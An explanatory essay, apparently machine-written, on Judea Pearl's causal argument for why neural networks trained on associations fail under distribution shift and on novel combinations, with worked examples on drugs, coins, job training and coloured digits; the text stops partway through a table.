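# Why deep networks trained on correlations struggle with new environments and new combinations: the causal account

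## Association, intervention and the causal argument

Most of today's artificial intelligence is built with deep learning. Engineers train a neural network, a program made of layers of simple connected units, on a large collection of examples instead of writing rules for the task. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. For each example, an algorithm measures how far the network's answer is from the right one and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current general-purpose systems this way and adds that the layers learn to detect features nobody coded by hand. In an image network, the first layers detect edges and basic shapes, and later layers detect faces and whole objects.

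A network trained on correlations can do well on new examples of the kind it was trained on but badly on other kinds. The new examples may come from a different environment, meaning a particular setting in which people collect data, such as a hospital, a country or a camera. They may also combine familiar elements in a new way, as when a system trained on cauliflowers and on purple things is given an image of a purple cauliflower. Researchers call success on new combinations compositional generalisation.

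One explanation for both kinds of failure comes from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who won the 2011 Turing Award for research on probabilistic and causal reasoning. On this account, the network learns which things go together in its data, but that isn't enough to predict what will happen when something changes one of them.

### What training optimises

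Suppose a hospital wants to predict whether patients will survive. Each of its records pairs x, what the staff wrote down about a patient, with y, which is 1 if the patient lived and 0 if not. The network is a function f that turns any x into a number between 0 and 1. Ordinary training pools all the records and searches for the weights that minimise the average error between f(x) and y, which statisticians call empirical risk minimisation. Under the standard measures of error, and given enough records and a flexible enough network, the best f outputs, for each x, the share of patients with that x who lived. In symbols, f(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x), the probability that Y is 1 among the cases where X happens to be x.

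That quantity expresses an association, a statistical dependence in observed data that describes how seeing X changes the probability of Y. An association has no direction. A falling barometer is a good predictor of a storm, and training would rightly give it weight. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl used the barometer to complain that algebra has no way to mark direction. An equation for working out the storm from the barometer can be used equally well to work out the barometer from the storm, even though the storm moves the barometer and not vice versa. Likewise, a feature that produces the outcome and one that merely accompanies it lower the training error by the same amount if they predict equally well.

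This is why such learning is called "associative". Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, puts deep learning on the same level as textbook curve-fitting, and notes that the computer scientist Adnan Darwiche had called it "function-fitting". Machine-learning researchers tend to reply that modern training does more than fit a curve because it is designed to avoid overfitting, which means learning the chance patterns of one sample. Pearl answers that, whatever the objective, a system stays at the level of association as long as it optimises some property of the observed data without reference to the world outside the data.

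The low error carries over to new cases only if they arise with the same probabilities as the training records. When the probabilities change, which is called distribution shift, the old error rate is no longer a guide to the new one.

### Mechanisms, and what it means to intervene

To work out what happens when someone changes something, one needs a description of how the data came about. Pearl's version is the structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four ingredients:

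- background variables U, whose values depend on factors outside the model;
- the variables V that the model explains;
- a set of functions F, one for each variable in V, which compute its value from its direct causes and from some of the background variables;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the background variables, which is where all the randomness comes from.

Each function represents a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. It is written with an arrow, v ← f(direct causes, background), because the equation runs one way only, like a program instruction that writes a value into memory. A mechanism is also assumed to stay the same unless someone intervenes on it. Later arguments rely on this assumption because it lets us change one equation and keep the rest.

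The smallest example in Bareinboim and colleagues' paper uses two dice. An observer sees only their sum, X, and their difference, Y. If the sum is 2, both dice show a one, so the difference must be 0, and P(Y = 0 | X = 2) = 1. Now suppose the observer decides to report the sum as 2 whatever the dice show. In the model, this replaces the equation for X with X ← 2. The dice and the equation for Y stay the same, so the difference is 0 in one throw out of six. Pearl writes this as P(Y = 0 | do(X = 2)) = 1/6. An intervention, do(X = x), sets a variable from outside and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

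The sum and the difference are statistically dependent because the same dice determine both, though neither affects the other. A common cause like this is called a confounder. Confounders are usually why observing a variable's value and setting it to that value lead to different predictions about other variables.

Pearl arranges questions about cause and effect as three rungs of a ladder, and he illustrates each with smoking in *Turing Award Winner*, a recent interview with The Peterman Post. The lowest rung, association, concerns what we can predict from observation, such as how long a man is likely to live given that he is a heavy smoker. The second, intervention, concerns the effects of actions, such as how long he would live if somebody forced him to smoke five packs a day. The top rung concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened otherwise, such as whether a man who is still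 alive and alert at 80 after smoking five packs a day would be as alert if he had not smoked. This differs from a question about smokers in general because the answer has to account for what can be inferred about his constitution from his survival.

Researchers can answer the question about forcing someone to smoke by running a randomised trial, which replaces whatever ordinarily leads people to smoke, or to take a drug, with a coin toss. They cannot answer the question about the old man with a trial, because nobody can run his life again. Pearl's rule is that answering a question on one rung of the ladder requires information from that rung or a higher one.

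### A drug that seems to save lives

Bareinboim and colleagues give a numerical medical example. A quarter of a population has a natural resistance to a disease, but nobody records who they are. Of the resistant patients, 95% have hypertension; none of the others do. Doctors see hypertension as a symptom to treat with a drug, so they prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with hypertension and 10% of those without. The drug raises survival from 70% to 100% among resistant patients and lowers it from 30% to zero among the rest.

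The records of 10,000 such patients, and the results of two blanket policies applied to the same 10,000, would look like this on average:

| | Resistant | Not resistant | Total | Survivors | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, doctors choosing | 2,150 | 750 | 2,900 | 2,150 | 74% |
| Untreated, doctors choosing | 350 | 6,750 | 7,100 | 2,270 | 32% |
| Everyone treated | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% |
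| Nobody treated | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 40% |

The top two rows are associations. The chance of getting the drug is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 for a resistant patient and 0.10 for the others. The treated therefore make up 0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.29 of the population. Only the resistant ones survive, and they are 0.215 of the population, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 0.215 / 0.29 = 0.7414. The same arithmetic for the untreated gives 0.3197. The difference is 0.42 (the paper prints 0.43, apparently a slip), so anyone who read only the records would think the drug was very effective.

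Now a health official orders the drug for everyone. The order replaces the doctors' rule with X ← 1 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The resistant quarter lives and everybody else dies, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.25. If the official bans the drug instead, 70% of the resistant and 30% of the others live, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.40. The difference is now −0.15, so on average the drug lowers the chance of survival by 15 percentage points.

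The sign flips because doctors prescribe the drug for hypertension, which is associated with resistance, so many of the treated patients had good prospects regardless of the drug. Resistant patients are 74% of the treated, 5% of the untreated and 25% of the population. Resistance, which is hidden, is a confounder because it influences both treatment (through hypertension) and survival. Seeing that a patient took the drug is therefore good evidence that he is resistant, but forcing him to take it is not evidence that he is.

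The drug still helps resistant patients. Under the doctors' habits, 44% of all patients survive, which is better than treating everyone or treating no one, because the doctors unknowingly tended to give the drug to the people it helps. The same model can also be used to answer the counterfactual question of how many untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. Of the 4,830 who died, 105 were resistant and would have lived, about 2%.

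For someone who builds predictors, "treat everyone" is a distribution shift. Suppose a network learns from the old records to predict survival from treatment. It should predict a 74% chance of survival for a treated patient, and this will be accurate on other records from the same years. Once everyone is treated, the network still predicts 74% for each patient, but only 25% survive. More records from the old years would not have helped, since they would only have made the estimate of 0.7414 more precise.

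The failure does depend on what the network receives as input. In the old records every treated patient with hypertension survived, and under 2% of treated patients without it did. Those two rates still hold after the order, because within each of the two groups the doctors' choices had nothing to do with resistance. A network with hypertension among its inputs would therefore be right about the new regime, and averaging its outputs over the population gives 25%. This is a case of a formula that Pearl uses to illustrate his method:

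P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over the values z of Z,

where Z here is hypertension. In such a case the effect is identifiable, meaning that the data together with the stated assumptions fix it uniquely. But the assumptions have to come from somewhere. To trust the formula here one must know that the doctors went by hypertension and by nothing else that bears on survival, and the columns of the table of records don't contain that fact. Of his own three-variable example Pearl remarks that the data can neither refute nor corroborate the assumptions behind it.

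A program can change a policy just as an official can. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, imagine a drugstore that lets a learning program set its prices. In the store's records, past changes in the price of toothpaste had no correlation with sales, so the program recommends a rise. A month later, sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies have all fallen. The previous manager had changed prices only when competitors did, but the program raised them when competitors had not, and customers went elsewhere. The recommendation fit the old records, but acting on it was an intervention that changed the pricing policy, so the records no longer predicted sales.

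### What Pearl claimed in 2018

That essay appeared in the same month as *The Book of Why*, which Pearl wrote with Dana Mackenzie, a mathematician turned science writer, and Pearl made the same case in several places that year. His formal claim was that passive observation cannot establish the effects of interventions, however much data there is. He told Quanta Magazine that the insufficiency of associations was "a mathematical fact, not opinion". His more speculative claim was that human-level AI cannot emerge from learning machines that lack a model of reality. Pearl and Mackenzie allowed that existing systems could reach the higher rungs in closed domains with fixed rules, such as chess, but called them brittle everywhere else. Pearl also told Quanta Magazine that he was very impressed by what curve-fitting had achieved, because nobody had expected it to solve so many problems.

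In a January 2018 paper, Pearl argues that a machine trained in one environment cannot be expected to do well when conditions change, unless the changes are "localized and identified". This is the paper's most important claim about new environments, and it comes late, in a passage on whether experimental results hold in other settings. Pearl writes that a system can cope with such changes only if it has a causal model of its surroundings, and that associations alone are not enough. He thought most of the remedies that machine-learning researchers had tried used only associations.

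His reason is that associations do not show which mechanism has changed. In the drug example, suppose that survival among treated patients drops from 74% to 50%. The disease may have grown deadlier, or doctors may have begun prescribing the drug to more people without hypertension, which changes the mix of patients but not the biology. The survival rate among treated patients is the same in both cases, but the sensible response differs.

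A year later, Pearl (2019) put the claim more carefully in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning*, the version published in a computing journal. He applies it there to robustness "in its broadest form", and says that the theoretical limits do not apply to prediction, diagnosis and recognition, where interventions and counterfactuals are secondary.

This is a large concession, because many networks only predict and recognise. A classifier that labels photographs does not set prices or prescribe drugs, so Pearl's limits do not seem to apply to it. They apply only if a change in the world, such as a move to another hospital or a vegetable of an unusual colour, counts as an intervention on the mechanisms that produced the training data. The causal argument needs this claim, which is separate from any claim about the ladder.

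### The argument in five premises

The argument below is a reconstruction. Pearl argues for premises 1, 2, 4 and 5 in the works above, though not as numbered steps. Premise 3 comes from later authors.

1. *Associations do not determine the effects of interventions.* The drug example is one instance. Bareinboim and colleagues prove a general version, the causal hierarchy theorem, for almost all structural causal models.

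2. *Distribution shifts are interventions on mechanisms.* Pearl treats a change of environment as a change in some of the mechanisms behind the data. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) develops the idea: real-world distributions are products of causal mechanisms, and a small shift usually alters only a few of them. Without that second clause the premise would be cheap. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which concerns agents that plan while seeing only part of their situation, shows that for variables with finitely many values some intervention can turn any mechanism's probabilities into any others. So one can always describe such a shift as an intervention. The description becomes informative when most of the mechanisms stay put.

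3. *Novel combinations are interventions too.* Atzmon, Kreuk and colleagues (2020), in *A causal view of compositional zero-shot recognition*, supply this step, and the purple cauliflower. If every cauliflower in the training photographs is white, whiteness helps to predict "cauliflower", and a network will use it. Whiteness is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other environments. They model the purple specimen as the result of do(attribute = purple, object = cauliflower), which cuts the link between colour and vegetable that held in the training set. Nobody need have painted anything. The intervention is a description of how the new image differs from the old ones.

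4. *Doing well under interventions requires causal information.* This is Pearl's claim about robustness, and it is stronger than premise 1. That associations fail to settle an answer in general does not yet mean that every system which gets the answer right must contain a causal model. The network that took in hypertension got it right with none, because its builders had happened to give it a suitable input.

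5. *Networks trained to predict acquire only associations.* Pearl rests this on his point that the objective function makes no difference. The premise concerns prediction from a fixed body of data; Bareinboim and colleagues place reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and observes the results, on the rung of intervention. The strong form is still in circulation. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies it to virtually all current language models and image generators, and holds that they are provably confined to the lowest rung. Pearl himself no longer goes so far where the data are text, as he told Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*.

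It follows that networks trained to predict will fail in new environments and on new combinations wherever association and intervention differ. Whether they differ can depend on the network's inputs. In the drug example, they differ widely for a network that receives only the treatment, but not at all for one that also receives the hypertension, although both were trained the same way on the same patients.

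## Why observed data do not settle the effects of interventions

The drug example shows that an association and an effect can differ. Premise 1 makes the stronger claim that records do not determine an effect. The drug example does not establish this, because adjusting for hypertension recovered the effect from the same records. Establishing it requires two models that produce exactly the same records but predict different results for an intervention, and such models are easy to build.

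### Two coins that usually agree

Suppose X and Y are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and they agree in 90% of cases. Their joint distribution, meaning the probability of each combination, is then 0.45 that both are 1, 0.45 that both are 0, and 0.05 for each kind of mismatch. If we observe that X is 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 0.45 / 0.5 = 0.9.

At least three structural causal models have this joint distribution:

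| Model | How X arises | How Y arises | Chance that Y = 1 if someone sets X to 1 | Chance that X = 1 if someone sets Y to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | a fair coin | a copy of X, with 10% errors | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X | a copy of Y, with 10% errors | a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Common cause | a copy of a hidden fair coin | a copy of the same hidden coin, with 10% errors | 0.5 | 0.5 |

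In the first model, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.9 because Y still copies X after someone sets X. In the other two models, X does not appear in the equation for Y, so setting X does not change Y.

More observational data would not help distinguish the three models. Any given row has the same probability under all three, and so does any dataset, however large. Two experiments would be enough to tell them apart, one that sets X and one that sets Y.

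In half of all cases X would have been 1 anyway, so setting it to 1 changes nothing. Y is 1 in 90% of these cases, which contributes 0.45 to P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). In the other half X would have been 0, and the data don't show how Y would have turned out with X set to 1. Y might always be 0 or always be 1, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) could be anything from 0.45 to 0.95. The width of this range is the share of cases in which the intervention changes X, so observed data narrow the answer least for interventions that depart most from past practice. If X were already 1 in 99% of cases, the range would be only one percentage point wide.

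### The causal hierarchy theorem

A theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues implies that the coins are a typical case. It concerns what they call collapse. For a given true model, the rung of intervention collapses to the rung of association if every model with the same observed variables and the same joint distribution also predicts the same effects for every intervention. Someone could then fit any model to the data and use it to calculate the effects of interventions. The rung of counterfactuals collapses to the rung of intervention if every model that matches the true one on all interventions also matches it on all counterfactuals. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the set of structural causal models for which any collapse occurs has measure zero.

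"Almost never" here means that the exceptions have measure zero. A number drawn at random between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly one half, although one half is a possible value. Likewise, a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. One exception is a model in which X is a fair coin flip and Y copies it without error. In that model, observations and experiments together settle every counterfactual.

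That exception concerns the top rung. There are no exceptions between association and intervention. For any true model, the proof constructs a rival that matches the observed data but gives different effects of interventions. The construction has two cases.

Suppose that in the true model, intervening on one variable changes another. A rival model can produce the same joint distribution with a single hidden variable. Each value of the hidden variable is a complete row of data, drawn with the same probability as in the true model, and each observed variable copies its entry from that row. No observed variable affects any other in this model, so intervening on one leaves the rest unchanged. This extends the common-cause model of the coins to any number of variables.

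Now suppose that no intervention in the true model changes any other variable. The rival model must then include an effect that does not show up in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery are two independent fair coins. In the rival model, a quarter of patients never take the treatment on their own and do not recover, but would recover if given it. Both models produce the same records. Yet treating everyone leaves the recovery rate at 1/2 in the true model and raises it to 3/4 in the rival, so a treatment can affect recovery even when the two are uncorrelated in the data.

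Observational data can lack much of the information needed to predict the effects of interventions. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) constructs a family of models in which a short description of fixed length is enough to answer every observational question, while the description needed to answer interventional questions grows with the square of the model's size. This gap remains even with unlimited observational data. It is a worst case, though, and ordinary systems may have much more regular mechanisms.

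### What a network can represent and what it learns

A neural network trained on enough data won't necessarily match the true causal model, even though a large enough network can approximate any function. Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) show why in *The Causal-Neural Connection*. They study structural causal models in which every mechanism is a neural network and all the randomness comes from uniform noise.

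Their first result concerns expressiveness, meaning what a network can represent with some setting of its weights. For any structural causal model whose variables have finitely many values, there is a network version that agrees with it on all associations, interventions and counterfactuals. Their second result concerns learnability, meaning what can be learned from the data. For almost every true model, some network version fits the observational data perfectly but gives wrong answers about interventions or counterfactuals. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that training has found the right weights, even though they exist.

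Xia and colleagues illustrate this with an invented study of diet and blood pressure. In the true model, a hidden factor influences both, and putting everyone on a high-vegetable diet would give 47% of people high blood pressure. They build four networks that all reproduce the observational data exactly:

- In one, diet affects blood pressure and there is no confounder. It gives 37.5%.
- In another, blood pressure affects diet. It gives 51.6%.
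- The last two have a hidden confounder, which the researchers tuned to make the answer as high or as low as the data allow. They give 64.8% and 21.1%.

A researcher would conclude from the first or fourth network that vegetables lower blood pressure, from the second that they have no effect on it, and from the third that they raise it. Xia and colleagues also build a fifth network that gets everything right, but they need the true equations to build it.

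Training cannot distinguish between these networks because the loss depends only on how well a network fits the joint distribution, and they all fit it perfectly. The network that training produces depends on other things, such as the starting weights and the architecture. Making the network larger adds more candidates, both right and wrong about the effects of interventions.

Some causal models produce data that are similar but not identical, so enough data could in principle tell them apart. *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) proves a limit on how well language models can do this after fine-tuning or from examples in the prompt. The proof covers only "lazy" training, in which the weights barely move from their starting values, so it doesn't rule out success for networks that learn new features during training.

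### What the theorem does not show

The theorem establishes that a rival model exists, so observed data can't guarantee the right answer about an intervention. It doesn't establish that the rival is at all likely. Suppose that in some field, nine out of ten pairs of variables that behave like the coins are cases of X causing Y. A learner that always answered 0.9 would be right nine times out of ten, and the theorem would still be true. So we can't use the theorem to predict how often a given network will be wrong about interventions.

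It also does not make every interventional question unanswerable. Collapse fails if two models that fit the same observed data disagree about even one intervention. The models may agree about many others, and where they disagree, the data may still limit the answer to a narrow range.

The theorem also does not cover training data that contain interventions, because experimental results are already second-rung knowledge. But such data are not always enough for a model to learn the effects of interventions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested language models on artificial worlds in which X and Y were negatively correlated even though X raised Y. As the share of interventional data in training rose from none to all across six mixtures, accuracy on the sign of the effect was 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so more experimental data did not steadily help. This is consistent with the theorem,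 which requires higher-rung knowledge but does not guarantee that a learner will use it well.

The theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing about the system beyond the data. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible, since much of their field is about combining data with assumptions. But *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that even correct causal assumptions do not settle the effects of interventions if the learner has the wrong joint distribution.

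### Assumptions that break the tie

**A known causal graph.** A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. It leaves out the form of the equations, so someone may know the graph without knowing the whole model. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme. Motivated people are more likely to enrol and also more likely to find work whether or not they enrol, so motivation is a confounder. Here are some invented figures for 1,000 people:

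| | Enrolled | Of whom employed | Did not enrol | Of whom employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivated | 400 | 280 (70%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| Less motivated | 100 | 40 (40%) | 400 | 120 (30%) |
| Everyone | 500 | 320 (64%) | 500 | 180 (36%) |

The programme seems to raise employment by 28 percentage points, but within each group the difference is only 10. Write X for enrolment, Y for employment and Z for motivation before the programme. The effect of enrolling everyone follows in three steps:

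1. By the ordinary rules of probability, P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | do(X), Z = z) P(Z = z | do(X)), summed over the values of Z.
2. Enrolling people does not change how motivated they were beforehand, so P(Z = z | do(X)) = P(Z = z).
3. If motivation is the only confounder, then among equally motivated people enrolment is as good as random, so P(Y | do(X), Z = z) = P(Y | X, Z = z).

The result is the back-door formula, P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), which also worked for hypertension in the drug example. Half of the people are motivated, so enrolling everyone gives an employment rate of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and enrolling no one gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The programme therefore raises employment by 10 percentage points.

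The formula is valid when Z meets the two conditions of the back-door criterion: no variable in Z is an effect of X, and Z blocks every path between X and Y that begins with an arrow into X. Whether Z meets them depends on the graph, and the same table can fit different graphs. Suppose staff recorded motivation after the programme, the programme itself motivated people, and there was no confounder. Then step 2 fails, the formula wrongly removes part of the effect, and the right answer is the original 28 points.

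The arrows in the graph have to be causal. Bayesian networks also have arrows, but they record only which variables are independent of which. Yang and Bareinboim note in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* that such a graph is not enough to answer an interventional question, because it encodes nothing beyond the first rung. For example, a chain from X through Z to Y implies the same independences as the reverse chain, but setting X affects Y only in the first.

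Even a correct causal graph may not be enough to determine an intervention's effect from observed data. If X affects Y and a hidden confounder affects both, there may be no observed variable Z to adjust for. Bareinboim and colleagues give two models that share such a graph and have the same observed joint distribution, but P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 5/8 in one and 1/4 in the other. When the graph has no hidden confounders, the data and graph together determine the effect of every intervention. When there are hidden confounders, some effects may still be identifiable from the data and graph, while others are not. Pearl's do-calculus, a set of three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do(), yields a formula for an effect whenever one exists.

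Sometimes an assumption about the form of the equations is enough to tell which of two variables causes the other. An additive-noise model assumes that the effect is a function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause, or Y = f(X) + N. For example, if X is the roll of one die and Y is the sum of X and a second roll, then Y is equally likely to be any of the six numbers from X + 1 to X + 6. The noise has the same distribution for every X, so the model fits. The reverse model, in which X is a function of Y plus independent noise, does not fit. When Y is 2, X must be 1, but when Y is 7, X can be anything from 1 to 6. The noise would depend on Y, so only the model in which X causes Y satisfies the assumption.

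For most functions and most kinds of noise, only one direction fits in this way. The best-known exception is a straight-line relationship in which both the cause and the noise follow a bell curve, since both directions then fit. The two coins are another exception, because copying with 10% errors works equally well in both directions.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) describes how the restrictions placed on causal models determine whether they can be learned from observation alone. Every model can be learned this way if the equations are linear, the noise is not normally distributed and there are no hidden confounders, but none can if hidden confounders are allowed and the equations can take any form.

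**Data from several environments.** Suppose that X is 1 in 80% of cases in a second environment, instead of 50%. If X causes Y and the copying mechanism is unchanged, P(Y = 1 | X = 1) is still 0.9, while P(X = 1 | Y = 1) rises from 0.9 to 0.97. If Y causes X and only the probabilities of Y have changed, P(X = 1 | Y = 1) stays at 0.9 instead. The conditional probability that stays the same therefore shows the causal direction, provided that only the mechanism of the cause has changed. But these data would not rule out a common cause, because a bias in the hidden coin of the common-cause model would produce the same figures as a bias in X. If people had set X themselves in the second environment, X would no longer follow the hidden coin, and the same figures would rule out a common cause.

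### The objection that every learner has assumptions

One can object that no real learner is like the one the theorem describes, because every real learner must favour some models over others to predict anything. The no-free-lunch theorems show that, without assumptions, no method of learning from examples is better than any other across all possible problems. Neural networks still do well because their built-in preferences happen to suit many real problems, and perhaps these preferences also suit many real causal structures.

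Ibeling and Icard accept the comparison. They present their own version of the hierarchy theorem as a similar result, showing that causal inference requires substantial assumptions. But a defender of premise 1 can reply that the two kinds of mistake are discovered differently. If a network's inductive biases don't suit a prediction problem, it will make errors on new data from the same source, and its engineers can change it. If it has learned the wrong causal model of the two coins, it will predict such data as well as the right model would, so no amount of testing on that data will reveal the error, which appears only when someone intervenes.

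Ibeling and Icard prove that if an assumption is strong enough to justify inferring counterfactuals from experiments in general, no amount of experimental data could verify it. Data can still refute some causal assumptions. For instance, if an additive-noise model fits the data in neither causal direction, the assumption of additive noise is wrong. But a fit in one direction does not confirm that direction, because a model with a hidden common cause can always fit as well.

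The objection does show that the theorem alone cannot prove that a particular network will fail. That depends on how well the network's preferences match the mechanisms in the world, which is an empirical question. The defender replies that there is no general reason to expect a match, since engineers mostly choose networks and training methods for how well they predict. A preference for simple models, for example, would not determine the direction of the arrow between the two coins, because the equations are equally simple either way.

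## Distribution shift as a change in causal mechanisms

The hierarchy theorem matters for a network that reads X-rays or labels photographs only if premise 2 is true, meaning that a new hospital or camera amounts to an intervention on some of the mechanisms that produced the training data.

Most of these interventions would be milder than do(X = x), which fixes a variable at a constant. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* calls this a hard intervention and distinguishes it from soft ones, which change the function or the noise in the variable's equation. When a network moves to a hospital with older patients, the intervention on age is soft. A different process brings patients to that hospital and produces a different spread of ages, whereas a hard intervention would make every patient the same age.

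### Three kinds of shift

Let X be the input to a predictor and Y the label, meaning whatever it is supposed to predict. Machine-learning researchers usually sort shifts by which probabilities change:

- In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not.
- In label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not.
- In concept shift, the relation between input and label itself changes.

These definitions don't mention causes. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) connected them to mechanisms by asking whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input.

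Suppose the task is to predict a weather station's average temperature from its altitude. Altitude affects temperature, so the input is the cause. Austria and Switzerland have stations at different altitudes, but the physics is the same in both. Moving from one country to the other is therefore a covariate shift, in which the mechanism that determines altitude changes but P(temperature | altitude) stays roughly the same.

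In diagnosis, the label is often a cause of the input. Suppose pneumonia leaves a shadow on the X-rays of 80% of the people who have it, and 10% of other patients have a similar shadow. In a hospital where 100 of 300 patients have pneumonia, 80 patients with pneumonia and 20 without it have the shadow, so P(pneumonia | shadow) is 80%. In a clinic where only 10 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, 8 patients with it and 99 without it have the shadow, so the probability is about 7%. Pneumonia still affects X-rays in the same way, and only the mechanism that determines who has pneumonia has changed. This is called label shift. A predictor trained at the hospital would greatly overestimate the probability of pneumonia in clinic patients with the shadow, but someone who knew the clinic's rate of pneumonia could correct it with Bayes' rule, without new X-rays.

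Now suppose a new strain leaves a shadow in only 40% of cases. This is concept shift, a change in the mechanism by which the disease affects the image. At the first hospital, P(pneumonia | shadow) would fall from 80% to 67%, and knowing the rate of pneumonia would not be enough to correct the old estimate.

Researchers don't always agree on whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. Schölkopf and colleagues treat reading handwritten digits as predicting a cause from its effect, because the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) suggest the opposite for most image classification. A human annotator looks at the picture and then labels it, so the pixels cause the label and P(Y | X) should be fairly stable. They contrast this with predicting a biopsy result from an X-ray, where the label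 does not come from the image. Whether a move to another hospital counts as covariate shift can therefore depend on who produced the labels.

Many predictors also take both causes and effects of Y as inputs. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows that the covariate shift assumption then holds only if the environment does not act directly on the effects, so this statistical assumption is also partly causal.

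### Independent mechanisms and sparse shifts

The weather example assumed that the altitudes could change without changing the physics. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* states the general assumption as the principle of independent causal mechanisms: the process that generates a system's variables consists of separate modules, or mechanisms, that do not influence or inform one another. Changing one mechanism leaves the others alone, and knowing one gives no information about another. For example, a list of the altitudes of Swiss stations would not help anyone work out how temperature depends on altitude.

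Researchers can test the claim about information using semi-supervised learning, in which a system trains on some labelled examples and many unlabelled inputs. The unlabelled inputs improve its estimate of P(X). If X causes Y, the principle implies that P(X) contains no information about P(Y | X), so the unlabelled inputs should not help. If Y causes X, they may help, because P(X) then depends on both mechanisms. Schölkopf and colleagues found that results from three earlier studies supported this prediction. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports a similar pattern in language processing. This evidence is indirect, though it comes from real datasets.

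The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis goes further. The joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T can be written in two ways:

P(A, T) = P(A) P(T | A) = P(T) P(A | T).

The joint distribution of altitude A and temperature T can be factored as P(A)P(T|A) or as P(T)P(A|T). Both factorizations are correct, but only the first follows the causal direction, because altitude affects temperature. Going from Austria to Switzerland changes only P(A) in the first factorization, but it changes both factors in the second. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that small distribution shifts usually change only a few of the causal factors.

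Premise 2 needs this hypothesis to be informative, but the hypothesis is hard to test without a separate measure of the size of a change. If "small" means that few mechanisms changed, the hypothesis is true by definition. Whether it holds also depends on the choice of variables. Dimming the lights changes nearly every pixel in a photograph, so the change is sparse only in a model that has a variable for lighting. Finding such variables from pixels is itself difficult.

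### Why direct causes are stable predictors

If mechanisms are independent, some predictors should survive a shift and others should not. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with three variables in a chain:

- X₁ ← noise with variance 10
- Y ← X₁ + noise with variance 10
- X₂ ← Y + noise with variance 1

The task is to predict Y from its cause X₁, its effect X₂, or both. The joint distribution is P(x₁) P(y | x₁) P(x₂ | y), with one factor for each mechanism. An intervention on X₁ replaces the factor P(x₁), and an intervention on X₂ replaces P(x₂ | y). Neither intervention changes P(y | x₁), so a predictor based on X₁ remains correct. By Bayes' rule, P(y | x₂) depends on all three factors, so a change in any of them can alter it.

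Ordinary training nevertheless favors using the effect, X₂, because it reduces the error. The best prediction from X₁ alone is X₁ itself, with an average squared error of 10. The best prediction from both variables is about 0.09 X₁ + 0.91 X₂, with an error of only 0.91. If the two larger variances rise to 20, the best weights become about 0.05 and 0.95, while the best weight when X₁ is used alone is still 1. If someone instead sets X₂ to a million, the original two-variable predictor outputs about 909,000, although Y is still usually within ten of zero.

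This stability can break if an intervention changes Y's own mechanism or if the predictor is missing one of Y's causes. In the drug example, treatment was a direct cause of survival, yet the survival rate among treated patients fell once everyone was treated. This happened because resistance, which also affected survival, was linked to treatment but absent from the records. To guard against this, a predictor needs all the direct causes of Y, or at least those linked to the ones it already has.

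### The coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues built a well-known image version of the problem to test a training method called invariant risk minimisation. They started from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and made each image in four steps:

1. Give the image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25% to get the final label.
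3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0.
4. Swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment: 20% and 10% in the two training environments, and 90% in the test.

The shape of the digit predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in every environment. Colour predicts it correctly 80% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. Colour is an effect of the label, and the environments differ only in the mechanism that produces colour, so this is a clear example of a sparse shift.

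Ordinary training pools the two training environments, where colour is right 85% of the time on average if they are equally large. For every 10,000 images, the expected counts are:

| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and colour both right | 6,375 | 750 |
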